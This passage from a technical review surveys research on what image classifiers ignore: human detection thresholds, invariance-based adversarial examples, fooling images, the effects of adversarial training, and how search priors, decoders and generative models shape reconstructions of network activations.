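The directions came from an early layer (conv1), a middle layer (layer3) and a late layer (avgpool) of an adversarially trained ResNet50. Kamao and colleagues summarised each layer with totals that leave out location, the same kind Brendel and Bethge had used for textures. They computed these totals for 1,000 photographs and used a statistical method to find the main independent ways in which the totals vary. They took the three strongest for each layer, and increasing or decreasing each one gave 18 directions.

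Eight people then compared photographs with altered versions. In each trial they saw the two pictures in random order for a fifth of a second each, then saw one of them again and said which of the two it was. The program made the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. The size of the change settles where people are right about 70.7% of the time, because the chance of two correct answers in a row is then 0.707 × 0.707, or about 0.5.

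People were least sensitive to changes from the early layer, conv1. For pictures 4 degrees from where they were looking, the threshold for noticing a change was about 51 units at conv1, against 0.51 at layer3 and 0.17 at avgpool. One unit is the standard deviation of that kind of variation across photographs. The units are not fully comparable between layers, so Kamao and colleagues also used contrast and three measures of image similarity to compare the originals with images whose changes were barely noticeable. Overall, these measures also showed that people missed larger differences when they came from conv1. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early processing matches human vision less well than its late processing does.

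This need not contradict the metamer experiments, where the early stages did best, because the two tests measure opposite faults. The metamer test measures whether people still recognise an image after changes that leave the network's response the same. Kamao and colleagues test whether people notice changes that do alter the network's response. Almost any change to an image alters the response of an early layer that records every fine detail, so the layer's metamers look like the source and people recognise them. The layer also responds to details that people miss, which counts against it in Kamao and colleagues' test.

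The conclusion about early layers is also fairly tentative. All the pictures appeared 4 to 12 degrees from the point of gaze, where vision is less sharp. For conv1, the threshold rose from about 51 units at 4 degrees to 71 at 12, so people looking straight at the pictures might notice more. Kamao and colleagues add that early human vision may be sensitive to different changes in different images, in which case directions drawn from a thousand photographs would suit it poorly.

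The method cannot yet show whether different people ignore the same differences. The thresholds varied somewhat from person to person (at conv1 and 4 degrees, the mean was 51 and the standard deviation about 10), but this shows only that some people noticed smaller changes than others. One person could have an invariance that others lack in any of the many directions the experiment did not test. A search for model metamers can find such a direction in a network by following the slopes of its activations, but experimenters testing people have to choose the directions in advance.

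## Can a network ignore changes that alter what an image shows?

People can't recognize anything in most late-stage metamers. A network would be making a worse mistake if it responded to a clear picture of a dog exactly as it does to a picture of a goose. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen and colleagues made pictures that cause this kind of mistake in a network that classifies ImageNet photographs almost as well as VGG19.

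They sort changes to an image by whether an "oracle", in practice a person, would still put the image in the same class. Ignoring a new pose or dimmer light is useful, because the class stays the same. Ignoring a change of object is excessive invariance. If *o*(*x*) is the class that the oracle gives an image *x*, then *x*\* is an invariance-based adversarial example of *x* when

*G*(*x*\*) = *G*(*x*) but *o*(*x*\*) ≠ *o*(*x*),

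where *G* can stand for a layer's activations, the logits or just the label. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, which changes the network's label but not the class that people see.

The same image can show both that a network is too sensitive to small changes and that it ignores large ones. Suppose a slightly altered photograph of a dog still looks like a dog, but the network labels it "goose". The small alteration changed the label, yet the network now gives the image the same label as a photograph of a goose, despite the different animal. A definition that requires only the labels to match is therefore too easy to satisfy. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that any digit a network mistakes for an 8 would count as an invariance-based example of every 8. They therefore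 require the new image to be close to the source, and they exclude noise by requiring that people recognise the image as another class. Jacobsen and colleagues set no limit on distance but matched all the logits, which is a much stricter condition than matching the label.

### Swapping the logits of two images

An exact match in the logits is easy to compute if the network can run backwards from its outputs. The fully invertible RevNet can do this because it drops the last step of the i-RevNet and has as many outputs as the image has values. It uses one output per class as a logit, and the others don't affect the label. With 1,000 classes and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, 149,528 outputs would be unused.

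To make the swap, Jacobsen and colleagues ran two images through the network, joined the logits of image A to the unused outputs of image B, and ran the network backwards from the combined list. For example, a network might take two inputs, *a* and *b*, and produce a logit of *a* + *b* and an unused output of *b*. Image A is (3, 1), with a logit of 4, and image B is (0, 9), with an unused output of 9. The combined list is (4, 9), so *b* must be 9 and *a* must be −5. The new image, (−5, 9), has the same logit as A but is about half as far from B as from A.

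The real results also resembled image B, apart from occasional coloured artefacts. Yet the network gives each of them the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gives image A. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that almost any content can be combined with any set of logits. The network is still a competent classifier. Its top label was wrong for 29.5% of the ImageNet validation photographs, which is close to the error rates of VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet18 (30.4%), though higher than that of ResNet50 (24.7%).

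This network keeps all the information about image B, because the unused outputs preserve it. In a version trained on handwritten digits, a separate classifier given only the unused outputs had an error rate of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% from the logits. The logits and the unused outputs therefore each contain enough information to identify the digit, but the label depends only on the logits. Although the logits fail to distinguish the two images, this doesn't show that the hidden layers confuse them.

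Jacobsen and colleagues repeated the experiment on an ordinary ResNet-152, which they could not run backwards. Instead, they adjusted various images over 3,000 steps to bring their 1,000 logits close to those of another photograph, without limiting how much the pixels could change. The match was approximate, but the images again kept their own content. This result alone is hard to distinguish from ordinary adversarial vulnerability, because a slight change to each starting image may have been enough.

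### Two spheres

Photographs have no exact rule for what counts as a change of class, so Jacobsen and colleagues also used an artificial task that has one. Each input is a list of 100 numbers giving a point on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10, and the network has to identify which sphere. A fully invertible network trained on 500,000 points made no errors on another 100,000. Even so, the researchers could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer. A classifier that used the outputs the network had ignored did not fail on these points.

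A network can classify test data perfectly and still miss a change that alters the correct label. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates inner points, of length 1, from outer points, of length 10, by measuring length from the first 99 numbers and ignoring the last. One number in 100 typically contributes only 1% of the squared length, so the classifier measures about 0.995 for inner points and 9.95 for outer ones. With a cutoff at 5.5, it gets practically every point right. But raising only an inner point's last number to about 9.95 makes its true length 10, while the classifier still measures 0.995 and labels it as inner.

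The same flaw produces ordinary adversarial examples on the outer sphere. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied a similar classifier that ignores 10 of 500 input numbers. An outer point can move along its sphere until so much of its length lies in the ignored numbers that the classifier labels it an inner point, even though its true class hasn't changed. No such attack works on inner points, so someone who tested only those would find the classifier perfectly robust.

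### Why training leaves class cues unused

Networks usually learn to classify by minimising cross-entropy, which for one image is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the right class. Suppose fingers and a greenish background already lead a network to give "tench" a probability of 0.99. The loss is then about 0.01, so learning the shape of the fish as well could reduce it by no more than that.

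Jacobsen and colleagues put this argument in terms of mutual information. *I*(*y*; *z*) measures how much knowing *z* reduces our uncertainty about the label *y*. An invertible network preserves everything in the image *x*, so with *s* for the logits and *n* for the unused outputs,

*I*(*y*; *x*) = *I*(*y*; *s*) + *I*(*y*; *n* | *s*).

The last term is the information about the label that the unused outputs add beyond what the logits provide. Cross-entropy training increases *I*(*y*; *s*), and once the logits determine the label, the last term is zero. But the unused outputs can still contain the same information about the label as the logits, and nothing in the training discourages this. If the images later change so that the cue behind the logits disappears, the other cues are still in the unused outputs, where they can't affect the network's prediction.

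The proposed remedy is a second classifier that tries to predict the label from the unused outputs alone. If *q* is the probability that it gives the right class, the new loss is

−ln *p* + ln *q*.

The second classifier learns to raise *q*, while the network learns to raise *p* and lower *q*. To lower *q*, the network has to move every cue to the class out of the unused outputs, and since it is invertible, the cues can only go to the logits. (A further term encourages the logits and the unused outputs to be statistically independent.)

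Jacobsen and colleagues prove that the logits will then hold all the information about the class even after the images change, provided that training has removed all such information from the unused outputs and the change in the images doesn't put any back. The proof also assumes that no cues work only in combination. For example, if the class depends on whether two switches are in the same position, neither switch alone provides any information about the class, and the proof doesn't cover a case where the logits encode one switch and the unused outputs encode the other. The theorem also concerns only information, so a network can still choose the wrong label when its logits contain the information needed to choose the right one.

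The first condition held only partly in practice. On handwritten digits, the new loss left the network's own error almost unchanged, at 0.38%, and raised the error when classifying from the unused outputs from 0.34% to 27.7%. Guessing among ten digits would be wrong about 90% of the time, so the unused outputs still contained a lot of information about the class. Even so, swapping them now changed a digit's style without changing which digit it was.

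A harder test added an artificial cue to the training digits and took it away afterwards. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the left edge gave away the class. In the other, each digit had its own type of background texture, which the experimenters later shuffled. All the networks made almost no errors in training. These are their errors afterwards:

| Network | Loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
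|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Fully invertible RevNet | cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Fully invertible RevNet | new loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The pixel result is striking because removing one pixel leaves the digit legible. Part of the improvement over the ResNet, which Jacobsen and colleagues emphasise, comes from the change of network. On the same network, the new loss reduced the errors by about 22 and 14 percentage points. These tests used only small images of digits, so they don't show whether the loss would work on photographs.

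### Confident labels for unrecognisable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, had already shown that a network can label an image with almost complete confidence when people can't recognise it. An evolutionary algorithm changed images at random and kept those that raised AlexNet's probability for some class, with no source image or activations to match. When it mutated pixels one by one, the images looked like television static, and 45 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes reached a confidence of 99% or more. When it mutated small formulas that draw regular patterns, the median confidence over all classes was 88%, similar to that for photographs.

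People see no other object in these "fooling images", so they are not invariance-based adversarial examples in Tramèr and colleagues' sense. But Nguyen and colleagues' explanation applies more widely. A classifier only has to draw boundaries between classes, so the region it assigns to starfish can be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. Many of the patterned images contain a cue to their class, such as the orange of a starfish against the blue of water. Many also repeat one element, and removing some copies often lowered the confidence slightly. The repetition resembles the repeated birds in the fc7 reconstructions, but here it increased the class score instead of leaving it unchanged.

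Training an ImageNet network to treat fooling images as a separate class reduced its median confidence on new ones to 11.7%. But the network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn with the same kind of formulas in the fooling class, so it had largely learned to detect the drawing method. Even 15 rounds of this training did not help a network trained on handwritten digits.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) starts from a real image and searches for an altered version that is at least a set distance away but still gets the correct label. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 kept the original label every time, with a confidence of about 1. Five people named 85% of the originals correctly but only 8% of the most altered versions, though the 8% comes from just 12 judgements. The labels also held for ResNet-152 on photographs from ten ImageNet classes and for a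 small transformer on CIFAR-10. Other networks mostly gave the altered images different labels, as they tend to do with metamers.

In Borji's ResNet-18, the layer before the logits did respond to the changes. A detector that measures how far that layer's activations are from those for ordinary photographs flagged every altered image, though the network's confidence did not reveal the changes. However, when Borji also made the search keep those activations normal, the detector flagged none of the resulting images, even though they were just as far from the source. So the layer's activations can look normal even when the image has changed a great deal.

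These are all fairly old designs. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) studies newer models that answer questions about pictures. On 11 questions from three benchmarks, three separately trained models all gave wrong answers with high confidence, although their answers hardly depended on the image. The parts of the models that process the image did respond to changes in it, so the problem probably arises later, where the model combines the picture with the question. This is a different fault from a vision network being unable to distinguish two pictures.

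### From a goose to a terrier

Jacobsen and colleagues' swap produces a single image and doesn't show what lies between it and the source. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, developed a method called level set traversal, which travels from one photograph towards another without losing the first one's label. It works on any network whose gradients are available. For a goose and a Scottish terrier, each step goes as follows:

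1. Find the direction from the current image to the terrier.
2. Find the gradient, the direction in which the loss for "goose" rises fastest.
3. Remove from the direction to the terrier whatever part lies along the gradient, and take a step along the rest.
4. Add a small correction that raises the confidence in "goose" again, and stop if the confidence has still fallen too far.

If the direction to the terrier were (3, 4) and the gradient pointed along (1, 0), the step would go along (0, 4). In two dimensions, this loses much of the progress toward the terrier. A photograph has more than 100,000 dimensions, so removing one of them loses very little.

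Balasubramanian and colleagues tried about 1,000 source photographs with five targets each. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the root mean square difference between the final images and their targets averaged 0.008, where 1 is the full range of brightness. That is about two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so people would see the target. The results for DeiT-S, a transformer, were similar.

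A picture of a terrier that differs so little from the original photograph but gets the label "goose" is also an adversarial example. However, ResNet-50's confidence in the source's class averaged 0.96 along the straight line from the source to the final image. When Balasubramanian and colleagues made adversarial examples with ordinary methods, the confidence fell almost to zero between the two ends. They describe the region that the network labels "goose" as star-shaped, with arms that reach from the goose to near-copies of pictures from any other class. If there are that many arms, teaching the network to separate particular pairs of classes is unlikely to remove them.

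### Does adversarial training help or hurt?

Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise, which suggests that it reduces excessive invariance. But Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), and later Tramèr and colleagues, reported that adversarial training can make networks more invariant to changes in the object shown.

The training limits how far images may change, measured as a distance in pixel values, and assumes that no change within that limit alters the object. But this distance is a poor guide to whether the object has changed. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which a pineapple has replaced a goldfinch, a change of length 19, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A network trained to ignore every change of that length would have to ignore the pineapple too. With a lower limit, the network would remain vulnerable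 to larger changes that people hardly notice.

The researchers tested this on handwritten digits, where networks can resist fairly large changes. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, then altered the test digit to look more like it, within a fixed limit. Forty people then labelled the results. When the program could change a small number of pixels by any amount, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 images. When it could change every pixel by up to 0.4 of the range from black to white, 37 images reached that level of agreement. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the 0.4 limit, and 88% of these attempts succeeded.

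Robust networks agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did on images that people thought had changed class. With the few-pixel changes, the ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time and five robust ones between 27 and 58%. With the 0.4 limit, agreement was 51% for the ordinary network and 8 to 27% for the robust ones. Networks trained to withstand larger changes also agreed with people less. The earlier paper's results were less clear-cut, because its ordinary network agreed with people on only 54% of the few-pixel images, slightly less than two of the robust ones.

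One of the defences came with a proof that it would keep the right label for at least 87% of test digits under any change within the 0.4 limit. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label stays right after every such change. The network kept the original label for 96% of the program's images, but its labels matched the ones people gave for only about 60% of those images and 12% of the handmade ones.

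Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem, because the digits in the collection are unusually tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in this collection, and changes within the limit barely affect it, but it is a poor guide to whether a person would see an 8. Training with rotated and shifted digits improved the networks' agreement with people, though networks trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

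These findings are consistent with the metamer results because the two tests use different images. Tramèr and colleagues looked at images close to the source and compared only labels. Metamers can be any distance from the source but must match its activations. A network can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose people see class A when a number *a* is below 2 and class B when it is above 2, and all photographs have *a* = 0 or *a* = 10. A network that has learned to withstand changes of up to 4 might compute *a* exactly and put its boundary at 5. Its metamers would all have the same *a* as their sources, so people would recognise every one. But the network would label an image with *a* = 3 as A, although people would see a B.

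Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, started from one photograph and searched for an image that matched a second photograph's activations in the layer just before the logits. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result usually still looked like the starting photograph, but with an adversarially trained one it came to resemble the second photograph. When they forced the search to stay near the starting photograph, it could still match the activations in the ordinary network but not in the adversarially trained one.

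The results differ in what has to stay the same and in how far the image may move:

| Study | What stays the same | Distance from source | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feather and colleagues | activations at a chosen layer | no limit | metamers easier to recognise |
| Engstrom and colleagues | activations before the logits | no limit in the main test | matching images look alike |
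| Tramèr and colleagues | label | small | more changes of object ignored |
| Borji | label | at least a set amount | none |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | confidence in one class | no limit | mixed |

In Balasubramanian and colleagues' results, adversarial training had mixed effects even on a single network. It improved ResNet-50 in that the final images were further from their targets (0.029 instead of 0.008) and some had visible traces of the source. But the network also stayed confident over a wider area. In the triangles between a source and two of its final images, its average confidence in the source's class was 0.83, compared with 0.56 without adversarial training. For DeiT-S, adversarial training lowered this average from 0.68 to 0.59, partly because the network was less confident about the photographs themselves.

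These ImageNet networks were also trained to withstand much smaller changes, of 4/255 per pixel, about a twenty-fifth of the 0.4 in the digit experiments. Few changes that small would turn one object into another. Tramèr and colleagues expect the conflict to appear with photographs once networks can withstand much larger changes.

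## How much of the picture comes from the method and not the network?

Matching a layer's activations narrows the result to a set of images, and the rest of the method determines which of them appears. Take two neighbouring pixels, *a* and *b*, and a layer that computes only *a* + *b*. If the source is (6, 1), any pair that adds up to 7 is a perfect match. Suppose photographs always have an edge at this spot, and that among those with a total of 7, four in five have (6, 1) and the rest have (1, 6). Four kinds of method would then give different answers:

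- A search without a natural image prior that starts from the noise (9, −8) raises both pixels equally, because both have the same effect on the total, and stops at (12, −5).
- With a smoothness penalty, the same search ends at (3.5, 3.5).
- A decoder, which is a second network trained to predict the image from the activations with the smallest squared error, gives the average of the photographs, (5, 2).
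- A generative model, which produces random samples that resemble photographs, gives (6, 1) four times out of five and (1, 6) otherwise.

All of these pairs match the source's activations exactly, so the activations can't be used to choose between them. The difference of 17 between the pixels in the first answer comes entirely from the starting noise, which the search left in place because removing it would not have improved the match. The second answer has no edge, and the third has a weaker edge than any photograph. The generative model always produces a realistic edge, but one time in five the edge runs the wrong way.

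### The smoothness penalty

Mahendran and Vedaldi used a prior because training a classifier leaves its behaviour on unnatural images more or less unspecified, and they thought that behaviour was of little interest. When they gradually removed the prior, random fine detail dominated and the content became harder to make out.

They also tested the smoothing prior on 13 people unfamiliar with this kind of research. They reconstructed 25 photographs from four AlexNet layers (the first and last pooling layers, relu3 and fc8) with no prior, a weak one (*C* = 100) and a strong one (*C* = 1). Each person repeatedly saw two of the three versions for the same photograph and layer, and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. People preferred at least the weak prior at every layer, and the strong one for the deepest.

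Participants in the study didn't have to name what a picture showed, so they could have chosen a clear picture of the wrong animal. The study therefore supports the claim that smoothing makes the pictures easier to read, but doesn't show that people read them correctly. Another test compared how often sharp and gentle changes of brightness occur in the reconstructions and in their sources. By this measure, strong smoothing brought reconstructions from the middle layers closer to their sources but made little difference to those from the deepest layers, where people liked it most.

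The penalty doesn't easily explain some features of the pictures. Several reconstructions from the fully connected layers of VGG-VD-16 have large green areas. The penalty treats all colours equally, so Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the green probably comes from the network.

Feather and colleagues measured recognition directly by adding Mahendran and Vedaldi's two penalties to their own search on an ordinary AlexNet and asking 20 people to name the resulting metamers. To give the penalties a good chance of helping, they set the one on extreme pixels to the strength that seemed to make a few examples most recognisable. They also tried steps 16 times as large as usual, because their usual step size produced rather grey images.

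With either step size, people recognised the smoothed metamers better than the ordinary ones, but less well than metamers from adversarially trained networks and much less well than photographs. At AlexNet's first ReLU, only 2 of 400 metamers made with the strongest smoothness penalty passed the checks on activations and labels, so Feather and colleagues used weaker penalties in the early layers. Even the smoothed metamers that passed tended to match less closely than those made without a prior, so some of the gain in recognition may come from the looser match.

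### Trained decoders

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder for each of several layers of AlexNet. Each decoder takes a layer's activations as input and produces an image in a single pass. They trained the decoders on the activations of ImageNet photographs, adjusting the weights to reduce the squared difference between each output and the original photograph.

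Squared error leads to averages. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) given the activations, a guess of *g* has an expected error of

½*g*² + ½(1 − *g*)²,

which is lowest at *g* = ½, a grey that the pixel never has. In general, the best possible decoder outputs the average of all natural images that produce the activations, weighted by how common they are. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this the expected pre-image. Whatever the possible images have in common stays sharp, and the rest blurs, so the amount of blur is a rough measure of the layer's invariance.

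The average need not lie in the pre-image. If a layer computes the size of the difference between two pixels, (6, 1) and (1, 6) both give 5, but their weighted average from the earlier example, (5, 2), gives 3. So a blurred picture from a decoder summarizes the images that match the layer's output, but the picture itself may not match that output.

The decoders' reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers closely resemble the sources. Their pixel error roughly doubles from conv5 to fc6, where Mahendran and Vedaldi's fox breaks into scrambled parts. The decoders instead produce a blurred image with the right colours and the main objects in roughly the right places, even from fc8 or the predicted class probabilities. Dosovitskiy and Brox conclude that the deep layers are much less invariant to colour and pose than one might expect. They note that Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures from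 those layers are sharper but have lost the colours and positions completely.

The two methods may give such different pictures of the same layers because colour and position account for only a small part of the activations, like the bird's pose in the earlier example. A search can then match the activations closely without getting colour and position right, whereas a decoder can learn to recover them from more than a million training photographs. If so, the decoder is the better guide to what information a layer contains, and the search shows which changes to an image have little effect on the layer's activations.

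A decoder also adds information that was not in its input. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained one on HOG, a hand-designed description of edge directions, computed from greyscale versions of the photographs. The decoder often coloured the sky, sea and grass correctly, although its input contained no colour. Other decoders turned random activations for AlexNet's fully connected layers into fairly realistic images. A natural-looking result is therefore not evidence that the layer contains what the picture shows.

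Dosovitskiy and Brox ran a good control for colour in fc8, though. They changed the hue of a red apple to green and to blue, and the decoder recovered the colour precisely. A decoder that relied on what apples usually look like would not have made one blue. The colour also survived when they set the five largest of the 1,000 activations to zero, so most of the information about it lies in the scores of classes to which the network gives a low probability.

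To check whether the decoders were simply too weak to produce sharp images, researchers also trained AlexNet's weights along with the decoder's. Reconstructions from the deep layers became much better. The same number of activations can therefore carry far more of the picture, and much of the blur comes from what AlexNet loses because it learned to classify.

In a later paper, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, reduced the blur by changing what the decoder had to minimise. The new loss adds up three terms:

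- the squared difference in pixels
- the squared difference in the activations of a comparison network
- a penalty when a third network, the discriminator, can tell the output from a real photograph

The second term alone would allow unnatural patterns, because many unnatural images have the same activations as a photograph. The discriminator, which is trained alongside the decoder, pushes it towards the most realistic of these images. The resulting reconstructions from AlexNet are sharp and natural-looking.

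The extra sharpness doesn't make the pictures more accurate pixel by pixel. When Dosovitskiy and Brox also used this kind of loss to compress and restore small images, the results kept more texture, but their pixel error was about 20 to 21%, compared with 15% for squared error alone. In their zebra example, stripes shifted by one stripe's width are twice as far from the correct image as plain grey is, though they look far more like a zebra. So when a sharp reconstruction shows stripes, their presence may come from the layer and their position from the decoder.

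### An untrained generator

In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) wanted clearer pictures than the smoothness penalty gives, without using anything learned from photographs. Their prior is a convolutional network that turns a fixed block of random numbers into an image. The network's roughly two million weights start out random, and the search adjusts them, instead of the pixels, until the image's activations match the source's.

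Such a generator can produce almost any image, including noise, but it produces natural ones more readily. Ulyanov and colleagues had it reproduce four targets: a photograph, the photograph with noise added, the same pixels in random order, and pure noise. It fitted the first two much faster than the others. A search that stops before the generator begins to reproduce noise therefore tends to end at an image with natural-looking structure.

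On AlexNet, the method gave much clearer images than the smoothness penalty, especially from fc6 and fc7, where the penalty's images were still noisy and the generator's were often recognisable. Ulyanov and colleagues judged these results by eye. They also found the generator's images more informative than those from a trained decoder, whose images tended towards the average.

The generator hasn't been trained on photographs, so it can't add learned details such as the colour of grass. But it applies the same filters everywhere in the image, which, as Ulyanov and colleagues note, tends to make patches resemble one another. If an fc7 inversion made with it shows a row of similar beaks, some of the repetition could come from the generator. *Readout Representation* used the same kind of generator for its reconstructions.

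### Sampling from natural images

A single picture can't show which of its details the layer determines. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, therefore built a model that produces many natural images for the same activations. If the animal's species is the same in every sample but its pose varies, the layer probably keeps the species and discards the pose.

Rombach and colleagues' method first compresses each image into a shorter code from which a decoder can restore it. An invertible network then separates this code into the layer's activations, *z*, and a list of numbers, *v*, for everything the activations leave out. Training makes *v* follow a bell curve that doesn't depend on *z*. To produce a sample, the program keeps *z*, draws a random *v*, runs the invertible network backwards to get a code and decodes it. Rombach and colleagues excluded unnatural images because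 they wanted only images that are likely given the training photographs.

They measured naturalness with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better. These are the scores for AlexNet on pictures of animals, next to those for Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder:

| Matched layer | Rombach and colleagues | Dosovitskiy and Brox |
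|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| fc6 | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| fc7 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| fc8 | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| class probabilities | 27.4 | 352.6 |

With the sampling method, images generated from the class probabilities are nearly as natural as those from conv5, even though the probabilities contain far less information about the source. The generator evidently fills in whatever the layer has lost. Image quality is therefore almost useless for judging how much a layer keeps, and only the variation between samples is informative.

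Neukirch and colleagues used a more powerful generator, a diffusion model. They left it unchanged and trained an additional network to feed the activations into it. The diffusion model also received a text prompt asking for a high-quality, detailed and professional image. When the activations came from all positions of the last spatial layer, the model needed little influence from the prompt, and too much distorted shapes and oversaturated colours. When it received only activations averaged over positions, which specify less about the image, it produced natural-looking images only with strong influence from the prompt.

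In a control experiment, Neukirch and colleagues gave the diffusion model only a class name, with no activations, and had the networks label the resulting images. ResNet50 assigned the intended class to 68% of these images, compared with 63% of its reconstructions that had kept their source's label. The corresponding figures were 71% and 76% for ConvNeXt, and 72% and 81% for SwinV2. Images that share only their class with the source can therefore do about as well on the label test as reconstructions.

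The reconstructions contain more information than the class. Pictures from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 closely matched the sources' colours and fine details, while those from ResNet50 usually had the right content and layout but less accurate colours and textures. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the networks, which is reasonable because the diffusion model was the same for all three. However, the networks took images of different sizes, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

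The generator also produces plausible pictures from activations that may not belong to any image. When Neukirch and colleagues averaged the activations of two photographs, the generator often combined the object from one with the background of the other. The match was usually worst for an equal mixture, which they take as a sign that such averages are not generally meaningful. They suggest adding a way to detect activations that the generator cannot handle reliably.

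For AlexNet's fully connected layers, the choice of method thus leads to very different pictures:

| Method | Typical picture | Main source of the missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Search without a prior | mostly noise | the starting noise |
| Search with a smoothness penalty | scrambled parts | the starting noise, after smoothing |
| Decoder with squared error | blurred scene with the right colours | the average of the training photographs |
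| Generative model | sharp, natural image | a random choice among likely images |

### How the prior changes the verdict

In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) suspected that such choices explained why earlier studies disagreed about whether deep layers have human-like invariances. They kept the networks fixed and changed only the prior. For each network, they took 100 images and, starting from random noise, searched for images that produced nearly the same activations in the layer before the class scores.

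They ran the search in three ways. The first used no prior. The second favoured images that people could understand. It did this by randomly changing the image's colour, size and rotation in each round, much as Mahendran and Vedaldi's jitter shifts it. They had also tried smoothness penalties, but the random changes gave the best-looking results. The third search rewarded images for looking different from the source.

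A reconstruction counted as aligned with human perception if it looked more like the source than like the starting noise. To judge thousands of images, Nanda and colleagues used LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on the activations of other image networks. They averaged four versions of it, two of them adjusted to fit human judgements. These are some of the shares of aligned reconstructions, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and on ImageNet:

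| Network | Training | No prior | Prior for clear images | Prior against resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 0% | 41% | 1% |
| InceptionV3, CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 23% | 65% | 3% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 63% | 79% | 0% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | ordinary | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | adversarial | 51% | 46% | 14% |

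The same ordinary ResNet18 has no human-like invariances when measured by the first search, but some when measured by the second. The prior also changes comparisons between networks. The adversarially trained ResNet18 leads InceptionV3 by 40 percentage points without the prior, but by only 14 with the prior for clear images. The choice of search made no difference for an ordinary VGG16 trained on ImageNet, which scored zero with all three.

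The starting noise affected the scores much less. Nanda and colleagues repeated the search that works against resemblance, this time starting from much fainter noise, and nearly all networks still scored close to zero. For an ordinary ResNet50 without a prior, the result looked more like the starting noise than like the source, as in the example with two pixels. Starting from different noise would change the picture but make it no easier to recognise.

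Only the tests without a prior included human judges. Three online workers judged each set of 100 reconstructions. They rated at most 5% of the reconstructions from ordinary ImageNet networks as closer to the source than to the noise, compared with 93 to 99.5% of those from adversarially trained networks. In a second task, they matched each reconstruction to one of three photographs. They chose correctly 33 to 38% of the time for the ordinary networks, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and 92 to 99% of the time for the adversarially trained ones. These results agree well with Feather and colleagues' experiments on naming metamers.

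LPIPS separated the two groups of networks in the same way, but its scores for the adversarially trained ImageNet networks were much lower than people's, at 53 to 59%. For the adversarially trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, searches without a prior averaged 63, 76.5 and 87% in different experiments, so small differences in the table mean little. The scores of zero for ordinary networks without a prior are more reliable, because people gave similar answers.

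The scores for the search against resemblance need more caution, because LPIPS both guided the search and scored the results. The search could exploit a flaw in LPIPS to produce an image that scores as unlike its source, even if people still saw the source in it. The examples that Nanda and colleagues show look nothing like their sources, but no survey confirmed this for the whole set. If people did find the rest equally unlike their sources, then even the adversarially trained networks would be responding alike to some pictures that people find completely different.

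Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks using the search without a prior, because the prior for clear images overestimates alignment and the one against resemblance makes almost all networks look equally bad. Without a prior, they found the best alignment in residual networks that combined adversarial and self-supervised training. Ordinary random changes to the training photographs raised the alignment of an adversarially trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 76.5%, but left ordinarily trained networks at or near zero. VGG16 did badly on CIFAR-10 even with adversarial training, though this difference between designs disappeared on datasets with more classes.

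### Photographs only, or any image?

The case for a prior is that people mostly use these networks on photographs. If a layer ignores the position of a spoonbill's legs, this affects how it handles real pictures of spoonbills, but a patch of noise that produces the same activations may never appear as an input. Ulyanov and colleagues call such matches artifacts, because training did not specify how the network should respond to them. A search without a prior will usually find them, since unnatural images vastly outnumber natural ones.

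Feather and colleagues object that a prior can hide the difference they want to measure. If a network is supposed to explain human vision, its activations alone should be enough to rule out noise. They also point out that it isn't obvious which prior to use for sound.

Both positions are sound, but for different questions. To learn which differences between photographs a layer ignores, it makes sense to look only at natural images, preferably several for each source. Testing whether a network has the same invariances as people requires removing the prior, because people can tell a bird from noise without one. A prior can also exclude images that a study needs. Nanda and colleagues found that they could not reconstruct noise sources with their prior for clear images, because it removed the fine detail that the match required.

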